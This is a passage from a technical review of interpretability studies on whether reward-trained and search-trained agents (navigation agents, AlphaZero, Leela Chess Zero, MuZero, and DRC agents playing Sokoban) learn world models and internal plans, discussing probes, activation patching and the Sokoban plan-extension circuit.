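The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers' method gives only a lower bound on mutual information. They trained another network to distinguish real pairs of memory and belief from mismatched pairs, and the better it did, the higher the estimate. In the shorter T-Maze, the estimate of 6.5 bits is reassuringly close to the maximum of 6.67. With a corridor of length 100, it reached about 7.0 out of 7.66. There is no such check in Mountain Hike, where the researchers also had to approximate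 the belief with a cloud of sample states. A falling estimate could mean that the agent had discarded information about the belief, or that the estimator had more trouble detecting it.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the memory stores its contents. Any reversible scrambling of the memory leaves the true value unchanged, and a memory that stored the entire history would carry as much information about the belief as possible. A high value therefore doesn't show that the network computes the belief in a way that resembles the update rule. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

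### When the agent can see

Better senses reduce the need for memory. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera. The trained network's plans overlapped with the true ones by 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for an untrained network. The trained network did better on a measure of accuracy that weights walkable and blocked areas equally, scoring 61.8% against 53.1%. The researchers couldn't repeat the transplant because the sighted agent's routes were already close to the shortest possible.

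One conjecture is that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. For example, an agent that can see a doorway doesn't have to remember it. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) offers some support for this. It suggests that a recurrent agent with rich visual input used a strategy closer to visual search. If so, giving a reward-trained agent more information about its surroundings can leave it with a less complete internal representation of them.

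Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that sighted agents still encoded which nearby locations they could reach, whether the target was visible and how far they had come from the start. The first two are often apparent from the current image, so they are weaker evidence of memory than the third. Masking certain individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour, so the agents relied on those neurons.

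Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, gave their agent a much narrower view, a 3×3 square of a 10×10 maze. The agent learned from sparse rewards through a mixture of reinforcement learning and evolution. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes, and it took shorter routes when it repeated a maze with its memory intact. Its internal activity correlated strongly with the shape of its paths. Disturbing the dimensions of activity most closely linked to those paths doubled the paths' length and halved the agent's success rate.

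This shows that the agent needs those dimensions to navigate. It is weaker evidence that the dimensions represent the maze, because activity that determines where an agent goes will correlate with its path whether or not it represents the maze. Li and Liu also measured a general loss of ability, whereas the Othello edits produced specific changes that the researchers had predicted.

### Planning-like behaviour in a foraging agent

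Memory of the past can support planning, but it is distinct from planning. Decoders could use the blind agents' memories to predict their positions 10 steps ahead better than chance, but not further ahead. The errors were especially large when an agent was about to turn back. As Wijmans and colleagues explain, an agent that knew it would have to turn back would not have gone that way.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a survival game called ForageWorld. The world is a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 area of it at a time. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Cows appear in patches that run out and slowly refill, so the agent has to leave each patch and return later. Every episode takes place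 in a new world.

The agents were model-free and had a recurrent memory of 512 units. They began each episode by looping out from the starting point in different directions, then moved fairly directly between patches they had already found. The reward did not explicitly encourage exploration. Agents without memory got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

To study how the agents chose between patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. This evidence is behavioural, as the researchers did not read the number of cows at each patch from the agents' memory. The statistical model had no variable for distance, and recently visited patches are likely to be nearby, so the preference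 for them might partly be a preference for short walks.

A linear decoder could use an agent's internal activity to estimate how far and in which direction the agent had moved over the previous 50 to 100 steps, or would move over the next 50 to 100. Its estimates were better than a baseline using average movement. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the prediction of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They describe the planning as implicit because the agent has no separate model of the world and no training objective for planning.

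However, these agents had an auxiliary prediction loss that trained them to report their current position. When the researchers removed it, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. So the decoder's success isn't evidence that reward alone produces a representation of position, at least in a form that a linear decoder can read. Removing the loss had little effect on the agents' movement patterns and reduced their performance only in large worlds, so much of the planning-like behaviour doesn't seem to depend on that representation.

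There is also a simpler explanation for the future predictions. The world has edges and the agents often return to the middle, so an agent far to the east is more likely to move west than east over the next 100 steps. A decoder that can read the agent's current position could use this to beat the average even if the agent has no plan. A better baseline would predict future movement from the agent's true current position. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan acknowledge that an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding moment by moment from memory or following a simple rule, and that these are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

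Experiments with real robots give more direct evidence on dynamics. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed 262 journeys by a physical robot. According to Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, its agent had learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that included a model of how the robot moves. Janny and colleagues found that the agent had learned realistic dynamics, which it used to forecast without relying on new sensor readings. This is evidence of a transition model, but a model of the robot's own motion may contain little about how the rest of the world changes. The researchers also found "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon" in the agent's memory, but this doesn't show whether the agent compared its route with any others before choosing it.

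## Concepts and look-ahead in board-game networks

Board games make it easier to test a network for planning, because the rules determine the result of every move and a chess engine can supply the best continuation. Researchers can then check whether the network encodes a specific future move. Most of this work concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that uses the same method.

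### What the networks learn from

An AlphaZero network takes a position and produces a probability for every move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result (the value). During training games, the program doesn't simply play the network's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the true rules to try out sequences of moves, spends most of its effort on lines that the network rates highly, and counts how often it tries each first move. Training pushes the value towards the final result of the game. It also pushes the move probabilities p towards the search's proportions π by reducing the error

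− Σ π(move) × log p(move)

If 600 of 800 simulations begin with the same knight move, the target for that move is 75%.

AlphaZero is not a purely reward-trained agent. Its value output learns from wins and losses, but its policy learns to predict the choices of a planner that has a perfect transition model. The policy is trained on the same error as a sequence predictor, except that its target is spread across several possible moves instead of being one recorded item. Any look-ahead inside the network could be a compressed imitation of the planner's search.

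The network also sees the whole board, so the facts worth probing for are the consequences of where the pieces stand.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined when such facts become readable during training. They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of many chess concepts in each position. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a linear probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at checkpoints throughout a million training steps. They penalized the probes for using many activations, which limited how much the probes could compute on their own. As controls, they trained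 probes on the raw input and probes to predict random numbers.

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Their accuracy began to rise after 16,000 steps, and R² at the tenth layer exceeded 0.75 by 64,000 steps. Starting at about 32,000 steps, many other concepts became easier to decode, around the time that the network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. Since the architecture and the probing method stayed the same throughout, the improvement must come from what the network learned.

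One concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes for this became more accurate from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. A probe's errors in estimating Stockfish's score also suggest this. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because its search plays exchanges out before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

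This is good evidence that the network computes some immediate consequences of moves. It is weaker evidence of a transition model, because a mate threat is also a property of the current position, and a network could learn to recognise its typical patterns without representing the position after the mating move. The study doesn't test whether the network uses the concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies a concept, and they explain that interventions on the board are awkward because they can change more than one concept at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

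Probes for some concepts, including threats, were most accurate in early layers and much less accurate in later ones. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A study that probed only the last layer would have missed these concepts. Probing for human concepts can also miss concepts that humans have no name for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games and developed a way to extract new concepts from the network without specifying them beforehand.

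### Recognising and using patterns in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared probe results with the behavior of an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on empty cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, a pair of one player's stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other.

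For each of nine patterns, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and others with its stones scattered at random. They subtracted a control probe's accuracy from the ordinary probe's. The control used boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way, which preserves all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. They also built 100 test positions per pattern. In those for helpful patterns such as the bridge, the agent wins only if it answers an attack on the pattern correctly.

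By the end of training, the probes could detect these patterns and the agent used all the helpful ones to win. It did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result no matter who fills them. The agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and the probes for them were less accurate. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have no reason to avoid a wasted move when it doesn't change the outcome. That fits the theory that training on results need not teach distinctions that don't affect results.

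The agent with its search generally began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve, and the policy network on its own improved later than the search. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds the patterns and the network then learns them by being trained to match the search. This is plausible, since the search uses the true rules from the start, but the exact order depends on how sensitive each test is. They counted a rise of 5% over the starting level as an improvement, and a pattern could be present in the network before a linear probe reaches that threshold.

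The network also learned the board's geometry from play, even though it received the board as a flat list of cells with no indication of which cells touch. About three quarters of the way through training, the weights for neighbouring cells had become so similar that each cell's closest matches were nearly always its true neighbours. The researchers didn't test whether damaging the encoding of a pattern such as a bridge makes the agent fail to complete one, so the link between encoding and use remains a correlation.

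### Two moves further on in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did make such interventions in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's policy network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change what it stores at one square and leave the rest alone. This network learned from the results of searches by an earlier model.

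The researchers wanted positions where simple rules would probably fail, so from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on what it encodes about h4.

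To test this, they used activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered the strong network's output but hardly affected the weak one's.
2. They ran the strong network on both the original and the altered board.
3. They ran it on the original again, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board.
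4. They measured how far the odds of the correct first move fell.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the logarithm of these odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced it by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

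They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information between squares, with a weight for each pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often gave a large weight to copying from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to 18%. This had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

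Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In each puzzle, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square it moves to. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

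Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's activity. Using activity after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Together these results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the network encodes a future move and that its current choice depends on that encoding. The test on piece heads is the best evidence about dynamics, because a rook's lines of attack from h4 matter to the first move only if a rook will get there. But the results don't show that the network represents the whole board as it would stand after two moves. Patching the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which would be surprising if the network simulated the game one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

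The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square that the first move reached, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could extract some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

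The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern both in the first three moves and later in the line, which suggests that the network has learned something more general than a rule for one depth. But in three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. The layer 12 head also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other lines. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

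Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own continuation. The network gave each of these moves a probability of about a half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. A comparison of two futures would produce this effect. However, the move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. The network could assess each line separately and compare them only when it turns its scores into probabilities.

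Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more evidence of separate assessment. They broke down the activity of BT4, a newer Leela network, into many features, each active in only a few situations. For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 most influential features. The overlap between the two sets averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, and fell to 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move. Some of this separation comes from the architecture, because the network calculates each move's score from the activity at only the move's start and end squares.

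Their case study shows how specific these computations can be. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gives another move. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if the pawn were defended, the probability of the capture fell to 9.3%. As in the Othello edits, the output changed in the direction expected from the rules. The researchers also traced the low original probability to a feature for one of White's own pawns, far from the mating square. Removing that feature raised the probability of the capture to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that the network gave when they took the pawn itself off the board.

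### When the network finds the move and plays another

Leela's look-ahead affects its choice but doesn't always determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and read out the move it would play if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at a middle or late layer but finally chose a different one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

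Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. The third move's square was unusually important, the same attention weight carried information back from it, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. They also found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activity in one of these layers so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

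The training signal doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose in 97% of cases. So a network can encode a winning continuation, assign the right values to the resulting positions and still play something else. An agent's bad move is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the relevant model, and finding a planning mechanism inside a network isn't enough to predict how it will act.

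The Leela experiments show that a network can learn to look several moves ahead without being explicitly trained to predict future moves. They don't show that reward alone would produce this ability, because every training target for the policy came from a search that had looked ahead.

### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero takes away the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on and learns a transition model to replace them. Its designers built that model in, so the question is what it contains. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes it with three functions:

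internal state = h(observations)

reward, next internal state = g(internal state, action)

policy, value = f(internal state)

MuZero's representation function turns what the agent has observed into an internal state. Its dynamics function, g, can then be applied repeatedly, which lets the search follow a sequence of imagined actions. In training, MuZero feeds the actions from a recorded stretch of play through g and compares its predictions at each step with the real rewards, an estimate of the value, and the proportion of the search that went to each move. Standard training never compares an imagined state with the next observation, so the model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect reward, value or policy, as value equivalence allows.

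de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, plotted the internal states of an agent trained on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position and speed describe the situation completely. The agent's internal states preserved most of this two-dimensional layout but stretched it, moving situations with very different values apart. Since the agent receives the car's state as input, the fact that its encoding preserves it is unremarkable. The stretching is more informative, because it reflects how far apart two situations are in terms of driving. Two situations can look alike in position and speed when the car can get from one to the other only by a long detour.

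The researchers then represented a successful run in two ways. They encoded every real observation with h, and separately encoded only the first observation and used g to generate the later states. The two sequences of states should have matched, but they diverged, and the imagined states occupied a different region from the real ones. What the agent learns about real situations may therefore not carry over to imagined ones, although the model's predictions could still be correct if f learned to make accurate predictions from both regions.

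He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's model predicts reward. They trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the discounted reward that a sequence of actions would really earn with the reward that the model predicted. Predictions over a few steps were almost perfect. The errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behaviour and within the 5 to 10 steps that it was trained to predict. They also grew as the actions became less likely under the agent's current policy. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents later learned. This seriously limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will earn more reward.

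To test how much planning the model supports, He and colleagues let the search explore without guidance from the learned policy. They also replaced the value estimates at the end of each imagined sequence of actions with random play inside the model, so that the learned values couldn't compensate for the model's errors. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, this unguided search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is accurate.

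MuZero thus has a transition model and uses it, but the model does not meet even the limited standard of value equivalence, because its value estimates are good only for policies close to the agent's own. These tests covered fairly simple tasks, and the quality of the model may vary by domain. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found better internal states in two board games, Gomoku and Go on a small board, than in Atari games, and that the search could correct some of the model's inaccuracies. However, that study added losses for reconstructing observations and keeping states consistent, so its agents were trained more directly to represent the world accurately than standard MuZero is.

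*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to also reconstruct its observations made its model more faithful to the environment but left its performance about the same.

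## How a reward-trained Sokoban agent represents its plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square in that direction is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and if that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win. The player also has to foresee the effects of a push many moves later. For example, if a target lies at the mouth of a corridor, pushing the nearest box onto it earns an immediate reward but may seal off another box at the far end.

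Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by training on the results of searches, which left open whether reward alone could produce the same ability. The most detailed evidence on that question comes from Sokoban agents. Since these agents already see the whole board, the question is whether their internal activity represents where the boxes will go.

### A model-free agent with time to think

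*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores a list of numbers for every square and updates it using the lists for that square and its neighbours, with the same weights for every square. A summary of the whole board also feeds into each update. DRC(3,3) has a stack of three layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the three ticks together make nine layer updates per move.

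The agent is model-free and learns a policy and a critic from reward. It receives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels. A large ResNet, a standard design for processing images, solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model, solved 84%. DRC also solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Guez and colleagues treated this benefit from extra thinking time as one sign of planning, along with success on new levels and learning from few levels. They chose to judge planning by behaviour, so their results don't show what happens inside the network.

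### Reading future pushes from the agent's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained on 250 million transitions (single steps of play). It solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the same set as its training levels. For every square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, either of which could be "never". They labelled each square according to what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

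Each probe had only 160 weights and read the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. A probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never", which is right for most squares, so Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both missed pushes and false alarms, and averaged it over the five possible answers. For box pushes, the score was about 0.93 in the second layer, compared with 0.25 for the same kind of probe given the raw contents of the square. For the agent's own steps, it was about 0.85 in the third layer, compared with 0.23.

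This comparison favors the network, because one raw square contains no information about nearby walls, while the network's numbers for that square can depend on the whole board. When the probes could read a 3×3 patch, the raw-input score for box pushes rose to 0.52, but the network's score rose only to 0.95. The network still scored much higher, and the small rise in its score is evidence that it stored most of the information about each square at the matching place in its memory.

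The agent seems to store its plan as something like directions attached to squares of the board, rather than as a sequence of moves such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues also trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

### Plans that improve before the first move

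To see how these arrows form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes predicted what the agent would later do with steadily increasing accuracy. In many levels, chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time, until they met. Some early chains led two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirected one of them.

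Specially built levels tested whether longer chains take more time. A box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent had to leave that target empty to reach another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three steps of standing still when it had length 14. One would expect this if information about the far end has to travel back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

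The chains also formed in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent. In the examples they give, the network found another route when they added a wall partway through a level to block the planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes kept its old plan.

### Changing the plan and watching the agent

The interventions show that the agent acts on these arrows. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory of squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the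 level by the long route.

| Intervention | Success with trained probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long path | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Make the agent push the box the long way | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The ranges cover the three layers. The random directions had the same strength as the trained ones and occasionally worked, which shows that disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained directions worked much more often, so the content of the edit mattered.

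In another experiment, edits to the agent's memory made it play better, which is harder to explain as disturbance. In 200 levels with a corridor, the agent always blocked the entrance unless it had extra time. Bush and colleagues added a single arrow to its memory, marking that it would later step into the corridor. The agent then often pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, changing its first push to fit the later step. The edit worked at some layers and not others, which suggests that the network checks for conflicts between planned steps at a particular stage of its computation.

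Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million transitions during the first 50 million transitions of training. Copies with more accurate plan representations gained more from five steps of thinking time, as did copies whose plans improved more during those steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to extend its plan, but many things improve together early in training, so a correlation within a single training run is weak evidence by itself.

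### A second agent on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and tested it on hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent pushed it in the new direction 49.3% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box against a wall it would later need to leave. The rest of the plan seems to override such edits.

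Edits to the agent's own planned steps changed its behaviour only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the best case. The earlier experiment succeeded over 90% of the time, but under different conditions. Bush and colleagues kept up their edits for many steps in levels with an obvious alternative path, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in difficult positions. In Sokoban, the agent's path depends mostly on which box it has to push next, so editing the agent's steps to contradict its plan for the boxes may have little effect.

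Their agent also had a habit of walking in circles before pushing anything. The plan in its memory changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent stand still for the first six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to delay irreversible moves until its plan was ready. Reward training apparently taught it to accept the small penalty for each step in return for more computation.

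### The circuit that builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how that same network constructs its plans. Its three layers have 32 channels each, and a channel holds one number per square, like a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the next 10 to 50, so the network can store different pushes for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

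To check the labels, researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier computation, forcing the network to recompute it from the current board and its other channels. This reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the best-case edits with the earlier probes. The probe edits were less effective because the probes drew partly on channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

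The plan grows through small grids of weights called kernels. A kernel computes the new value for a square from the old values around it. The *plan extension kernels* come in a few kinds:

- A forward kernel extends a push to the square where the box would arrive.
- A backward kernel extends it to the square from which the box must have come.
- A turning kernel does the same but switches to another direction, and has smaller weights than a straight one.

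Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread along a path in the same way as positive ones and weaken it.

A short path shows how these parts work together. Squares 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row from left to right, with a wall to the right of square 3. The box is on square 1, and the target is directly below square 3. Squares 1 and 2 have walls below them, so the solution is to push right twice and then down. Suppose that straight kernels pass on 0.8 of a value, turning kernels pass on 0.4, and each update adds what arrives to the existing value. The weights are illustrative, and the real network also limits the size of its values.

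The board supplies the starting values. Pushing right from square 1 gets 1, because the box is there. Pushing down from square 3 gets 1, because that push would put a box on the target. The wall to the right of square 3 has a constant −1 in the "box right" channel. Leaving out the downward pushes that walls block, the values develop as follows:

| Possible push | Start | After one update | After two updates |
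|---|---|---|---|
| Right from square 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Right from square 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Right from square 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| Down from square 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.48 |

In the first update, "right from square 2" receives 0.8 from square 1, because a box pushed right from square 1 arrives at square 2. It also receives 0.4 from square 3, because pushing right from square 2 moves a box to square 3. This connects the forward and backward chains. In the second update, the forward kernel adds 0.96 to "right from square 3", but the wall, which had already subtracted 0.8, subtracts another 0.8. "Down from square 3" gains 0.48 and is clearly ahead, so the plan is right, right, down.

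When two directions are both possible from a square, the network's short-term channels inhibit one another, and the strongest shuts off the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They tested the pruning in a similar way. They found cases where a planned push lost more than half its strength in one step after the value at a neighbouring square had become negative, and they made that value positive. This preserved the planned push 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, probably because negative values in the short-term channels also help to choose between directions.

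A prediction based on this account also held on larger boards. The network trained on boards of 10×10 squares, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its path values fade before the two chains can meet. If the kernels extend the plan, strengthening them should help. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve a type of zigzag level up to 25×25, when it had previously failed beyond 15×15. For these tests, the researchers had to replace the last part of the network, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that chose the actions. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

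### Part of a transition model

The kernels encode part of a transition model because they shift activity on the map to match the effect of the action. A push to the right moves a box one square right, and the forward kernel for "box right" moves the activity one square right. Negative values at walls encode that some pushes are impossible. In Othello-GPT, researchers have found evidence about transitions only for moves that have already been played, whereas the Sokoban kernels compute the results of pushes that the agent has not made and may never make. The theorems about general agents don't explain this, since the agent has only one goal.

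The kernels are only part of a transition model, because they track where a single box would go, while a complete model would give the whole next board for any board and action. The researchers claim to have found only "some components" of such a model.

There is also some doubt about whether the network plans in the strict sense of comparing predicted results. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they couldn't find any representation of a plan's value. The later work shows that the network does represent competing routes side by side and follows the stronger one, but strength isn't quite the same as expected reward. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes for a box, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer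 one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. A short route is normally complete first, so the network usually picks short routes without ever measuring their length. This rule of thumb for comparing possible futures works well in ordinary levels.

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the agent picks, for no apparent reason.

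### How much depends on the grid

DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square of the board, each update combines neighbouring squares, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. A single kernel, applied at every square, can therefore encode the rule that a push moves a box by one square. An architecture without these features would first have to learn the board's layout and then learn the same rule separately for many places. In experiments by Guez and colleagues, a similar recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps. This shows how much the grid helps, but not whether that network planned.

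Repeated ticks matter less than layers. Bush and colleagues found similar plan representations in a DRC agent with nine layers and only one tick per move. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five steps of thinking time let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels. An agent with one layer and nine ticks also formed plans, but it solved only 84.9% of unseen levels and gained 0.8% from thinking time.

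They also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. Interventions at the first block were very successful. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found a plan in a ResNet that affected its actions, but their other main findings about DRC did not hold for the ResNet. So the plan doesn't require a recurrent memory. But the 24-block ResNet also kept a separate place for every square throughout its blocks, so it doesn't test whether the plan requires a grid.

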